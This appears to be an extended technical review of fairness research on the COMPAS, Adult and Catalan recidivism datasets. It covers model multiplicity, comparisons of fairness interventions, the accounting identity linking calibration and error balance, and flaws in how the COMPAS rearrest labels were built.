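| Learner | COMPAS, non-white (%) | COMPAS, white (%) | Adult, women (%) | Adult, men (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 23.2 | 22.1 | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| Random forest | 53.9 | 53.6 | 11.2 | 28.4 |
| Decision tree | 62.3 | 64.2 | 18.2 | 37.7 |

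Logistic regression is by far the most stable of the three on both datasets. Predictions are much less stable on COMPAS than on Adult, as we would expect if more people in COMPAS are close to the threshold. Race makes almost no difference to stability on COMPAS, unlike what Marx and colleagues found for violent rearrest. On Adult, predictions are at least twice as likely to be unstable for men as for women, probably because few women have a predicted chance of high income near one half.

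Predictions with low self-consistency tend to be wrong more often. On Adult, the random forests' predictions were wrong about 17 per cent of the time overall, compared with close to 40 per cent for people below the 0.75 cut-off. A prediction with high self-consistency can still be wrong, since all 101 models can make the same mistake.

### Whether averaging removes the disparity

Cooper and colleagues used this pattern to build a method that makes no prediction for people whose self-consistency is below 0.75 and takes a majority vote of the models for everyone else. With logistic regression on COMPAS, the error rate fell from 33 per cent to about 28 per cent, but nearly a quarter of defendants got no prediction. A second version first averages groups of 51 models and then compares 101 of these averages. It left out only about 4 per cent of defendants, and its error rate was 31 to 32 per cent.

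After applying these methods, Cooper and colleagues found that almost every benchmark was close to fair without any fairness intervention; Adult was one of two exceptions. On COMPAS, they report that false positive rates for non-white and white defendants differed by only 1.8 to 3.0 percentage points. They argue that much of the unfairness reported in earlier papers comes from testing only a few models and treating their random variation as a real disparity.

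The COMPAS results don't support so strong a conclusion. In the paper's tables, the false positive and false negative rates add up to the total error rate, so they must be shares of everyone in a group. The usual false positive rate, which ProPublica used, is a share of only those with no new arrest. For single logistic regressions, false positives were 14.7 per cent of all non-white defendants and 12.6 per cent of all white ones. The other figures in the table imply that 51.1 per cent of non-white defendants and 61.1 per cent of white defendants had no new arrest. Dividing by these shares gives false positive rates of 28.8 and 20.6 per cent, a difference of 8 points instead of 2. The same conversion gives these gaps:

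| Gap between non-white and white defendants (points) | Single models, on average | Voting and abstaining | Averaging first |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives as a share of the whole group | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| False positive rate | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| False negative rate | 16 | 21 | 18 |
| Positive predictions (demographic parity gap) | 14.5 | 18.7 | 15.6 |

By the usual fairness definitions, averaging and abstaining leave large gaps between groups on COMPAS and make some of them larger. The demographic parity gap grows most with decision trees, from 10.1 to 22.9 points under the first method. When models split almost evenly on a set of people, those people get about as many positive as negative predictions in either group, so including them brings the groups' averages closer together. Leaving them out widens the gap among the rest.

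On Adult, whether women or men have the higher false negative rate depends on whether the rate is a share of everyone in the group or only of its high earners. Single logistic regressions produce false negatives for 5.5 per cent of all women and 12.2 per cent of all men. The figure for women is lower because only about 11 per cent of them have high incomes. Among high earners, the models miss 48 per cent of women and 38 per cent of men.

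Cooper and colleagues' warning against relying on a single run still holds, because the 101 models often make different predictions for the same person. On COMPAS, though, averaging over those runs does not eliminate the racial gaps.

### Choices about preparation and testing

Models can differ even when trained on the same data. Hsu and Calmon describe a 2001 experiment in which the statistician Leo Breiman trained a neural network 100 times from different random starting points and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

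Deliberate choices also affect fairness results. On bank data, Simson and colleagues found that different ways of preparing the same dataset could change how models ranked on fairness. An earlier paper, *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023), varied nine design choices in models that used newer US census data to predict whether people on low incomes had public health insurance. The choices included which features to use, whether to drop small racial groups from training, how to group ages and incomes, which learner to train and where to set the decision threshold. Trying every combination produced 61,440 results.

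Each model's fairness score was the larger of two gaps between racial groups, one in true positive rates and one in false positive rates. The scores covered the entire range from 0 (no gap) to 1 (the largest possible gap), and their correlation with accuracy was only 0.19. The decision threshold, the method of splitting the data into training and test sets, and the interaction between the two accounted for about 77 per cent of the variation in fairness scores. Repeating the experiment with five random seeds gave very similar results, so chance in the split was not the main cause of the spread.

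They then left the models unchanged and evaluated each one in 28 ways, such as merging all racial minorities into one group, leaving out small groups, or testing only on people from one city. For 95 per cent of the models, the choice of evaluation alone could change the fairness score by at least 0.9. A developer could therefore make a model with a large gap look fair by choosing a convenient test, a practice the three researchers call fairness hacking.

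Such extreme swings are less likely when researchers compare two large groups on COMPAS or Adult. The census data had nine racial categories, the smallest with about one person in 10,000, and the score used the largest difference between any two. If a test set contains only two people from a group with a given label, the group's error rate for that label can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent. Researchers who drop or merge the smaller racial groups on COMPAS avoid this problem, but they cannot detect disparities that affect those groups.

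### Gaps that change on new data

A model can have a small gap between groups on its training data and a larger one on new people. This is called fairness overfitting, by analogy with a model that memorises its training examples and then predicts badly on new ones. Suppose the women in a small training sample happen to have unusually few earlier offences. A model trained to equalise predictions for men and women can fit its weights to that accident, but the adjustment will be wrong for the next sample.

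In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025), Laakom, Chen and colleagues trained neural networks on COMPAS without a fairness penalty and with three kinds of penalty, using training sets of different sizes. All four methods showed fairness overfitting, a difference between the gap between men and women in the training data and the same gap in the test data, especially when there was little training data. Compared with training without a penalty, some penalties slightly reduced this difference and others increased it, sometimes doubling it. A penalised model could still have a smaller gap on new people, so models are better compared by their test gaps.

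Laakom and colleagues also derived upper limits on fairness overfitting. One limit for the demographic parity gap depends on the group sizes n₀ and n₁ through the term 1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2). With 100 training examples, this term is 0.038 if the groups are equal and 0.058 if they split 80 to 20. Unequal groups therefore loosen the limit, though the actual overfitting may be well below it.

Gaps can also shrink on new data. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a risk tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. They trained new models on people released in earlier years and tested them on people released in 2019. For simple scoring models with whole-number weights, the largest difference in false positive rates between any two demographic groups fell from 30.1 points in training to 2.5 in testing.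 For boosted trees, it fell from 17.8 to 11.4. However, the training and test samples were not comparable. For releases from 2015 to 2018, the training data included only people who had reoffended, because the five-year follow-up for the others had not finished in time. The gaps may therefore have changed because the population did.

### A risk tool on which similar models mostly agree

Singh and Castillo mainly asked how often similarly accurate models disagree. They built a dataset of about 17,500 prison releases, with 43 features for each person. The label was a return to prison for a new sentence within five years, not a new arrest. They then found 78 scoring models that had small gaps in error rates and were within one point of the best model on the training objective. Two of these models drawn at random gave the same prediction 91 per cent of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly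 70 per cent of people.

The Catalan models agreed far more often than their accuracy requires. Singh and Castillo proved that average agreement is lowest when the models' mistakes are spread as evenly as possible over the population. The two models in the ten-person example are at this minimum, agreeing about only four people. The scoring models from which the search began had a test accuracy of about 65 per cent. For 78 models that are each right 65 per cent of the time, the minimum agreement is 54 per cent. The Catalan models exceeded it because they tended to be wrong about the same people. Their weights varied considerably, but most disagreements were about people close to the decision threshold.

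Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements left fewer models that could disagree. Each model had to have small gaps in error rates, and a worsening risk factor could only raise its score. Marx and colleagues required only accuracy, so their search on COMPAS could include models with odd combinations of weights.

Marx and colleagues also searched for the models that would disagree most, while Singh and Castillo searched for models with small gaps and then counted the disagreements. A random pair of Catalan models disagreed about 9 per cent of people, while the 17 per cent on COMPAS is the most that any competing model disagreed with the baseline. About 30 per cent of people in the Catalan test set got conflicting predictions from the pool, compared with 44 per cent in the exhaustive COMPAS search and 10 per cent in the cruder one. These figures don't show that COMPAS has much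 more predictive multiplicity than the Catalan data.

The results also differ because Cooper and colleagues resampled the training data for every model, whereas all 78 Catalan models were trained on the same set. The Catalan result therefore doesn't show how much predictions would change if the prisons collected a new sample of the same size.

Even when models agree on most people, the remaining cases still need a decision. In a survey by Meyer and colleagues, members of the public most often wanted a human expert to handle these cases and liked a random choice least. They also strongly opposed using one model and ignoring the disagreement.

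Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest risk score from any model in the pool, on the principle that doubt should favour the defendant. In their test, this reduced the false positive rate from 43.0 per cent for the original scoring models to 27.8 per cent. Accuracy rose from 64.6 to 71.2 per cent, but predicting that nobody would return to prison would have been right about 71 per cent of the time. The rule also missed 31.1 per cent of the people who did return, compared with 17.0 per cent for the original models.

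## What comparisons of fairness methods on these datasets show

Singh and Castillo's rule, which gives each person the lowest score from a pool of models, changes predictions after training. Other fairness interventions change the training data or the training itself. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey that found nearly 400 interventions: 123 that change the data, 212 that change the training and 56 that change the predictions.

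### Changing the data, the training or the threshold

Reweighing changes the data. It gives every training example a weight, chosen so that the label no longer depends on the group once the weights are applied:

1. Find the share of people with each label, overall and within each group.
2. For each combination of group and label, divide the overall share by the group's share. The result is the weight.
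3. Train an ordinary learner, multiplying the cost of each mistake by that person's weight.

In Adult, 30.4 per cent of men and 10.9 per cent of women have a high income, compared with 23.9 per cent of people overall. A high-earning woman therefore gets a weight of 23.9/10.9 = 2.19.

| Weight | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 2.19 | 0.79 |
| Low income | 0.85 | 1.09 |

After reweighting, a mistake about a high-earning woman counts nearly three times as much in training as one about a high-earning man. In the weighted data, 23.9 per cent of each sex has a high income. The model's predictions can still differ by sex because it uses features, such as occupation and weekly hours, that differ between men and women.

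Interventions in training usually take one of two forms, which Angelozzi and Arcolezi write roughly as follows:

constraint: minimise the loss, subject to gap ≤ τ

penalty: minimise the loss + λ × gap

The loss measures how badly the model fits the training labels, and the gap can be any measure of disparity. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.32 and a gap of 0.18, and another has a loss of 0.33 and a gap of 0.05. With λ = 0.01 the totals are 0.3218 and 0.3305, so training selects the first model. With λ = 1 they are 0.50 and 0.38, so it selects the second. A constraint with τ = 0.10 would exclude the first model. Exponentiated gradient reduction, a common way to impose a constraint, trains a model, checks which group's results break the constraint, raises the penalty for the mistakes responsible, and trains again. After many rounds, it makes each prediction with a model drawn at random from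 those it has trained.

Group-specific thresholds are applied to an ordinary model's scores, without changing the data or the training. The method calculates each group's true and false positive rates at every possible threshold, then picks the thresholds that give the fewest errors while keeping the gap between groups within a limit. The usual target is equalised odds, which means that both rates are the same in every group.

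One threshold per group can rarely equalize both the false positive rate and the true positive rate exactly, so the method may have to make some predictions at random. Suppose the best it can do for group B is a false positive rate of 20 per cent and a true positive rate of 60 per cent. The scores are more informative about group A, where some threshold gives 15 and 65 per cent. The method can replace the predictions for a random fifth of group A with random ones that are positive 40 per cent of the time. Group A's false positive rate becomes 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 40 = 20 per cent, and its true positive rate becomes 0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 40 = 60 per cent. This equalizes the rates only by making group A's predictions worse. The method also requires each person's group at prediction time, while reweighing and penalties require it only during training.

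### Reading a plot of accuracy against disparity

Papers on fairness methods often plot each model as a point showing its accuracy and a gap between groups. The table gives six such points for each dataset, from experiments by Li and colleagues. The gap is the demographic parity gap between men and women, and each figure is an average over four learners and three random splits.

| Method | What it changes | Adult accuracy (%) | Adult gap (points) | COMPAS accuracy (%) | COMPAS gap (points) |
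|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Nothing | 84.9 | 18.1 | 64.6 | 28.4 |
| Correlation tuning | Data | 84.5 | 13.3 | 65.1 | 6.0 |
| Adversarial training | Training | 84.1 | 4.8 | 65.0 | 34.8 |
| MAAT | Combines two models | 84.4 | 10.2 | 65.1 | 14.9 |
| Equalised odds post-processing | Predictions | 82.6 | 10.5 | 60.9 | 4.0 |
| Reject option classification | Predictions near the threshold | 77.6 | 3.6 | 64.7 | 5.7 |

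One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both axes and better on one. On Adult, adversarial training dominates equalised odds post-processing, with higher accuracy and a smaller gap. The other five points form the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model dominates. The frontier narrows the choice, but a court or lender still has to decide how much accuracy a smaller gap is worth.

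The constant predictor belongs on every such plot. It treats everyone alike, so its gap is zero, and its accuracy on this version of Adult is about 75.2 per cent. Using an ordinary model for a random share of people and the constant prediction for the rest gives a point on the straight line between the two. Using the ordinary models for a random fifth of people would give a gap of 3.6 points and an accuracy of 77.1 per cent. Reject option classification has the same gap and an accuracy of 77.6 per cent, only 0.5 points higher than this random mix.

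It looks much better when judged by balanced accuracy, which is 78.1 per cent on Adult, compared with 76.8 for the ordinary models and about 55 for the lottery. It predicts high incomes much more often, which lowers its accuracy because most people have low incomes.

The choice of disparity measure can also determine whether a method appears to improve fairness. Adversarial training cut the demographic parity gap on Adult from 18.1 to 4.8 percentage points, but increased the difference between men's and women's true positive rates from 9.6 to 21.8 points.

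### Rankings that change with the data

The same method can also do well on one dataset and badly on the other. Adversarial training has the second-smallest gap in the table on Adult but the largest on COMPAS, where the gap is larger than with no intervention.

Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) built an open benchmark for *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, running a range of fairness methods on many existing datasets and scoring them by several fairness measures. The methods' results changed with the random split into training and test data, and the researchers suggested that interventions might be more brittle than previously thought. They also found that many of the fairness measures were strongly correlated, though the adversarial training result shows that two of them can still move in opposite directions.

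Later work traced some of the fragility to how researchers run their experiments. *FairPrep* (2019) used some of the same datasets and methods, and found that stricter evaluation practice and data cleaning could change how well an intervention worked. *FFB* (2023) attributes conflicting results in earlier papers to inconsistent data preparation and splitting. Simson and colleagues repeated their experiment on differently prepared versions of the bank data, this time with the fairness methods from Friedler's benchmark, and the fairness rankings were again unstable.

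Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test so far in *Bias Begins with Data*. They assembled FairGround, a collection of 44 tabular datasets, counting different versions of the same data separately. Combining each dataset with its protected attributes gave 136 test cases. On each, they ran seven fairness methods and a plain logistic regression with five random splits, for 5,440 models (8 × 136 × 5). They then subtracted the logistic regression's scores from each fairness method's scores.

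Many of the differences were 0.01 or less on measures that run from 0 to 1, so in those cases the intervention had almost no effect. Where a method did reduce a gap, predictive performance often fell. Adversarial training, a grid search over differently weighted training problems, and the re-encoding method from the 2013 paper by Zemel and colleagues tended to rank well. But their rankings varied widely between test cases, and no method was consistently best. The re-encoding method sometimes failed to produce a usable model.

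The team also trained models to predict where each method would work. On average, the most useful input was how well the other features predicted the protected attribute. This fits Panero and colleagues' finding, on artificial data, that fairness reduces accuracy more when the features carry more information about the group. Differences in base rates were important for some methods and almost irrelevant for others.

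FairGround also shows what researchers miss by using only the most popular datasets. When the team ranked seven methods by gaps in error rates, each came first on at least one of the 44 datasets. Three never came first on Adult, COMPAS or German Credit, so a researcher who tested only on those might have rejected methods that work best elsewhere. To make a more informative benchmark, the team then selected 22 datasets on which the methods' effects were as different as possible. These include three versions of COMPAS, with groups defined by age or sex instead of race, but not Adult.

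### Comparing methods on equal terms

Papers disagree partly because they compare methods that start from different models or allow different gaps in error rates between groups. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that both problems have made group-specific thresholds look worse than they are. A new method may perform better only because it uses a better model. Researchers also usually require thresholds to make error rates exactly equal but allow the new method a small gap, which reduces accuracy less.

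Cruz and Hardt addressed the second problem with a version of the threshold method that accepts any chosen gap. They addressed the first with unprocessing, which takes the scores of a model trained for fairness and sets new thresholds for each group to maximise accuracy alone. Suppose an ordinary model has 86 per cent accuracy and a gap of 15 points, while a fairness method has 84 per cent accuracy and a gap of 5 points. Neither is better on both measures. If unprocessing raises the fairness method's accuracy only to 85 per cent, the ordinary model has the better scores, and adjusting its thresholds to a gap of 5 points will probably give higher accuracy than the fairness method's 84 per cent.

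"Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness" compares fairness methods on 11 tasks from six datasets. For each task, the study trained 1,000 models, using 50 different settings for each of 20 combinations of learner and fairness method. It then unprocessed every model, which means resetting each group's decision threshold to maximize accuracy with no fairness constraint. The study chose the most accurate unprocessed model, regardless of its fairness, and adjusted its thresholds to reach a series of target gaps in error rates between groups. At every target gap, this model was at least as accurate as all the others, within the margin of error.

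The chosen model always used boosted trees. On three of the five main census tasks, it came from a fairness method, which had apparently helped by producing more accurate scores. A 2016 theorem by Hardt and two co-authors explains why adjusting thresholds works so well. If a model's scores are close to the best possible, adjusting its thresholds is close to the best possible way to equalise error rates. The theorem has exceptions, but Cruz and Hardt saw no sign of them in their data.

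Cruz and Hardt's result applies only indirectly to COMPAS and Adult. One of their six datasets is a much larger modern counterpart of Adult, but they left out COMPAS because of problems with how its data were gathered. They also studied only gaps in error rates, so the result may not hold for demographic parity.

The equalised odds method in Li and colleagues' table also adjusts predictions after training, but it lost 2.3 points of accuracy on Adult and 3.7 on COMPAS, probably because it did not use scores. *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment* explains that the 2016 method sets thresholds when it has scores, but flips some predictions at random when it has only yes-or-no predictions. Li and colleagues describe their version as one that modifies output labels. Random flips reverse confident predictions as often as doubtful ones, which loses more accuracy than necessary.

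The starting model may also explain why correlation tuning seems to remove most of the COMPAS gap without reducing accuracy. The ordinary models in that comparison average 64.6 per cent accuracy, more than two percentage points below the logistic regression in Kher and colleagues' tests. The two studies use different data and features, but with a stronger starting model, the tuning might have reduced accuracy.

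To find out how much future methods could improve on these datasets, Wang and colleagues estimated the highest accuracy any model could reach at each level of disparity, given the features. They call the discrimination that no algorithm can remove "aleatoric discrimination", and the gap between a real model and the estimated limit "epistemic discrimination".

A perfect predictor makes no errors, so its error rates are equal across groups. Wang and colleagues found that ignoring how well the features can predict the outcome gives a limit of nearly 100 per cent accuracy, whatever the gap in error rates between groups. Their algorithm starts from that figure and repeatedly rules out combinations of error rates that no model using these features could produce. The estimated limit falls with each round but never drops below the true one. No real method can exceed the true limit, so if a method's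 accuracy is close to the estimated limit, the estimate must be good and the method must be nearly optimal.

Two existing methods, one that applies a constraint during training and one that adjusts predictions, came very close to the estimated limit on both Adult and COMPAS. Wang and colleagues conclude that testing new fairness methods on these datasets has diminishing returns. They trained and tested on the same complete dataset to exclude sampling error, so their results describe what is possible with plentiful data. A method trained on a few thousand examples could still fall well short of the limit.

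The limit also depends on the quality of the data. Wang and colleagues erased 10 per cent of the feature values for men in Adult and for white defendants in COMPAS, and 10, 50 or 70 per cent for women and Black defendants. They filled each blank with the feature's most common value. As more values went missing, both the limit and the accuracy of the fairness method they tested fell. Requiring equal error rates forces a model to do as badly on everyone as it does on the group with the worst data. Collecting the missing values would raise the limit, which no fairness intervention can do.

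### Language models against conventional methods

Li and colleagues mainly asked whether large language models offer a better way to reduce gaps. They compared eight conventional methods with eight that work through a model's prompt. Each prompt contains 16 labelled examples from the training data, followed by a description of a person in words and a request for a prediction. The prompt-based methods differ in how they choose or alter the examples. In one, half the examples come from each group and half have the favourable label. The six tasks used two protected attributes from each of three datasets: Adult, COMPAS and one of credit card customers.

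The conventional methods were more accurate on average and had smaller gaps between groups. On Adult, with groups defined by sex, they averaged 83.4 per cent accuracy and a gap of 10.8 points, compared with 78.5 per cent and 15.4 points for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Across all six tasks, their demographic parity gaps were 48 per cent smaller. GPT-5 and three other models of its generation did no better on Adult, averaging 76.6 per cent accuracy with groups defined by sex, though stronger models have appeared since.

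Accuracy was especially uninformative on COMPAS. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini was right 64.3 per cent of the time, almost as often as conventional learners without an intervention (64.6 per cent). But GPT-4o-mini's gap by race was 60.8 points, more than twice the conventional learners' 28.7.

Earlier papers reported better results for language models, which Li and colleagues attribute to test sets with equal numbers from every combination of group and label. When Li and colleagues switched from such a set to a random sample of Adult, the average gap between men and women rose from 7.4 to 16.2 points. Most of that increase is to be expected, because a balanced test set gives both groups the same base rate, which removes one of the main causes of a demographic parity gap.

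Much of the rise in error-rate gaps could be noise. The difference in true positive rates by race went from 9.0 to 17.2 percentage points, but each random sample had 512 people, of whom only about 11 would be non-white with a high income. A true positive rate measured on 11 people has a standard error of about 14 points, and because the gap is an absolute value, errors in either direction can make it larger.

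Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on the full set of examples, removed most of the difference in accuracy. A fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini reached 87.1 per cent accuracy on Adult and 67.5 per cent on COMPAS, about the same as the best conventional learners in other studies. Its gap by race on COMPAS was 43.2 points. The gaps usually shrank when Li and colleagues applied a conventional method to the training data before fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned models were not significantly better than the conventional ones in any of the 18 fairness comparisons.

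Angelozzi and Arcolezi also found conventional fairness methods useful for models trained on artificial, privacy-protecting data, including versions of Adult and COMPAS. Reweighing, reject option classification and equalised odds post-processing were the most reliable ways to narrow gaps between groups, though reweighing often reduced accuracy somewhat. Constraints applied during training preserved accuracy better but narrowed the gaps less. In Li and colleagues' table, by contrast, adversarial training did best on Adult, which is another reason not to expect one kind of intervention to work best everywhere.

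### The accounting identity

Elzayn and Goldin (2026) make the best case that accuracy matters to fairness, though the results so far make it look almost irrelevant. In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, they prove that for a large class of models, two familiar kinds of disparity add up to a total that shrinks as accuracy improves.

The result applies to scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole, whether or not they are calibrated within each group. The two disparities are those in Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, measured by degree:

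- Miscalibration is the difference between two groups in the share with a positive label, among people with the same score.
- Imbalance is the difference between the groups in average score, among people with the same label.

Each difference gets a weight: the share of all people who have that score or label, multiplied by each group's share of those people. The identity is then:

total miscalibration + total imbalance = mean squared error × D

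Mean squared error is the average squared difference between the score and the label, which is 1 or 0. D is the first group's share of the people with positive labels minus its share of the people with negative labels. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget. The data determine D, so the total can change only if the error changes.

The proof uses covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Y is the label, G is membership of the first group, and Z is the score. Splitting the covariance of Y and G by score gives total miscalibration plus the covariance of Z and G. Splitting that second covariance by label gives total imbalance plus a remainder. For a yes-or-no label, the covariance of Y and G is the variance of Y times D, and the remainder is the variance of Z times D. Total miscalibration and total imbalance therefore add up to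 D times the difference between the two variances. For a calibrated score, that difference is the mean squared error.

In ProPublica's counts, for example, 61.9 per cent of the Black and white defendants with a medium or high score had a new arrest, compared with 31.8 per cent of those with a low score. Using these two rates as the scores makes the scores calibrated overall, with a mean squared error of 0.226. Black defendants were 66.3 per cent of the people with a new arrest and 54.7 per cent of those without one, so D, the difference between these shares, is 0.116 and the budget is 0.0263.

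| | Black minus white (points) | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| New arrests among people with a higher score | 3.8 | 0.100 | 0.0038 |
| New arrests among people with a low score | 6.1 | 0.127 | 0.0078 |
| Average score of people with a new arrest | 5.9 | 0.104 | 0.0062 |
| Average score of people with no new arrest | 6.4 | 0.132 | 0.0085 |
| Total | | | 0.0263 |

The first two rows show miscalibration, the kind of disparity Northpointe cared about, and the last two show imbalance, which was ProPublica's concern. A method that doesn't lower the error can reduce one pair of disparities only by increasing the other. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem follows, since all the disparities can be zero only if the error or D is zero.

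Elzayn and Goldin checked the identity on COMPAS, Adult and two other datasets. They trained four learners on more and more features, adjusting the scores each time to keep them calibrated overall. As the error fell, the total also fell, staying close to the predicted line. They then tried interventions from two standard software packages and a penalty on imbalance. Methods that reduced one disparity tended to increase the other and to lower accuracy, and the lower accuracy raised the total. On COMPAS, penalising imbalance among people with a new arrest reversed the direction of the imbalance among everyone else.

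The identity gives a good reason to look for better features but little reason to prefer one learner to another on COMPAS. Scoring every defendant at the overall base rate would give an error of 0.249 and a total of 0.0289. The commercial score's total is only 9 per cent lower. Learners with similar errors have similar totals, so they differ mainly in how they divide the total between the two kinds of disparity.

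The identity also doesn't justify ranking models by the share of predictions they get right. It uses squared error, which can fall when a model improves its probabilities without moving anyone across the threshold. The total doesn't include demographic parity, so a more accurate model can have a larger gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions.

The name "total unfairness" is also misleading, because the total adds up disparities that can favour different groups. In the COMPAS table, Black defendants were rearrested more often than white defendants with the same score, so the score understated their risk. But among people with the same outcome, Black defendants had higher scores. The first disparity favours Black defendants and the second works against them, yet the identity adds them. Disparities with opposite signs cancel out, so the total can be zero even when each is large.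 The total also gives little weight to small groups. If a group makes up 2 per cent of the people with a given label, its weight is about a twelfth of what it would be if the groups were equal in size, so a severe disparity would barely affect the total.

Elzayn and Goldin acknowledge that their measures can miss unfairness caused by errors in the labels. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, a model that predicts arrests more accurately has a smaller total, even if it predicts who offends less accurately.

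## What the COMPAS label measures

Predicting arrests more accurately helps a court identify future reoffenders only if arrests and offences largely coincide. A positive label in the COMPAS file means ProPublica found a new jail booking in public records, for an offence after the defendant's COMPAS screening and within two years of it. A negative label means ProPublica found no such booking, which can happen for many reasons besides good behaviour.

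### From an offence to a row in the file

The police never hear about most offences. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites a national survey of crime victims, which estimated that people reported only about two in five violent incidents to the police in 2019. A defendant who commits an unreported offence usually looks the same in the data as one who commits none. Reporting is generally more common when the victim is Black, and most violence is between people of the same race, so violent offences by Black people may be somewhat more likely to reach the police.

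Drug offences rarely have a victim who reports them, so finding them depends more on where officers patrol and whom they stop. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, cite evidence that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, but that police are more than twice as likely to arrest Black Americans for drug offences.

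Even when the police know about an offence, they may not find the offender, and they sometimes arrest the wrong person. ProPublica also required a jail booking, so a defendant sent home with a court date would probably not count as reoffending. Officers have more discretion over minor offences than serious ones, so racial differences could arise at this step too. The file does not record the people they let go.

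To connect each arrest to a COMPAS score, ProPublica then downloaded about 80,000 records from the county clerk's website and matched them by first name, last name and date of birth. A typing error in a name or date can link a defendant to a stranger's arrest or miss the defendant's own arrest. ProPublica checked 400 random cases and estimated that 3.75 per cent of matches were wrong, plus or minus 1.8 points.

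ProPublica did not report the matching error by race, and its check of 400 cases was too small to compare groups well. If those cases had the same racial mix as the 7,214-person file, about 205 defendants were Black and 136 were white. With groups this small, the difference between their error rates has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way, as large as the matching error rate.

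The court records came only from Broward County, so a defendant who left the area and was arrested in another state would probably have a negative label, as would one who died. Barenstein raises both possibilities but could not measure either. The race column also has problems, because it records an official's classification. Bao and colleagues cite a study of criminal justice data in which officers classified people's race inconsistently, except for those they designated as Black.

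### The follow-up mistake

ProPublica's criminal records end on 1 April 2016, so it could follow people for two years only if the county had screened them by 1 April 2014. ProPublica applied that limit to people without a new arrest but not to people with one. If the county screened two people in October 2014 and police arrested only one of them again that winter, ProPublica kept that person in the file and removed the other.

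Barenstein found the mistake by plotting the number of people by screening date. The file contains 998 people screened after 1 April 2014, all with a new arrest. Removing them lowers the two-year rearrest rate from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent. A survival analysis, which can include people with incomplete follow-up, gave 34 per cent for the larger set of 10,331 defendants, so 36.2 per cent is much closer to the truth.

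The next table shows how the correction changes the results for Northpointe's score, with medium and high scores again counted as predictions of rearrest.

| | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| Base rate | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| False positive rate | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| False negative rate | 37.4% | 37.3% |
| Accuracy | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 61% | 52% |

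A smaller example shows why only some of these numbers change. Suppose a correct file has 100 people with a new arrest and 200 without, and a score misclassifies 30 per cent of each group. A mistake then adds another 100 people with a new arrest, and the score misclassifies 30 per cent of them too.

| | Correct file | File with 100 extra people |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 70 | 140 |
| False negatives | 30 | 60 |
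| False positives | 60 | 60 |
| True negatives | 140 | 140 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 30% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Positive predictive value | 54% | 70% |

Each error rate is calculated from people with only one of the two labels, so adding more people with one label doesn't change it as long as they have similar scores to those already in the group. Accuracy also stays the same, because the score is equally accurate for both labels. Positive predictive value rises because true positives double while false positives stay the same.

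The COMPAS data are close to this example. In ProPublica's file, Northpointe's score correctly classifies 62.6 per cent of people with a new arrest and 67.7 per cent of people without one. Of the 998 extra people, 62 per cent had a medium or high score, compared with 63 per cent of the others with a new arrest.

A researcher who compared learners by accuracy would therefore have no reason to suspect the data. But the correction raises the constant predictor's accuracy from 54.9 to 63.8 per cent, which shrinks the commercial score's lead over it from 10.5 points to 2.1. A model trained on the corrected data could do better by adapting to the lower base rate, but the constant predictor it has to beat would still be about nine points more accurate than before.

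When the results are split by race, ProPublica's finding about error rates barely changes, but the measures Northpointe preferred change more. Positive predictive value falls from 63 to 55 per cent for Black defendants and from 59 to 49 per cent for white defendants. The accuracy gap between the two groups grows from 3.2 to 6.5 percentage points.

A model could raise its accuracy by learning the mistake. Given the screening date, it could predict a new arrest for everyone screened after 1 April 2014 and be right in all 998 cases. If it used Northpointe's score for everyone else, its accuracy on ProPublica's file would be 70.6 per cent. That five-point gain is larger than most published differences between learning algorithms on COMPAS, but it would be useless to a court.

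### Outcomes that nobody could observe

Other people are missing from the data because of what a judge decided. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes a similar problem at a company that made small loans. Its records showed repayment outcomes only for applicants whom a loan officer had approved. If a model would have approved someone the officer rejected, nobody could check whether the model was right. Researchers call it the selective labels problem when a past decision determines whose outcomes the data include.

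Jail decisions affect the COMPAS data because a defendant in custody has little opportunity for a new arrest. ProPublica therefore did not count time in custody. It dropped people who had no new arrest and less than two years of freedom, but kept people with a new arrest however long they had been in custody. Barenstein's analysis shows that this exclusion removed roughly a tenth of the people without a new arrest, even among those screened before mid-January 2014. If judges held Black defendants more often than similar white defendants, the exclusion would remove more Black defendants without a new arrest and make the Black rearrest rate look too high.

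A randomised trial can recover some of the missing information. If a court shows an algorithm's advice to judges in a random half of cases, researchers can calculate how much the advice changes the judges' error rate. They still cannot calculate exactly how the algorithm would perform alone, because it might release people whom every judge would hold.

Suppose judges hold 20 per cent of defendants and the algorithm would release half of those. Nobody knows how these people, 10 per cent of all defendants, would have behaved if released. If all of them would have reoffended, the judges were right about them and the algorithm was wrong. If none would have, the algorithm was right and the judges were wrong. The difference between the two error rates could therefore be anywhere from 10 points in the judges' favour to 10 points in the algorithm's, a 20-point range that is far larger than the differences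 between learners on COMPAS.

### Arrests as a measure of violence

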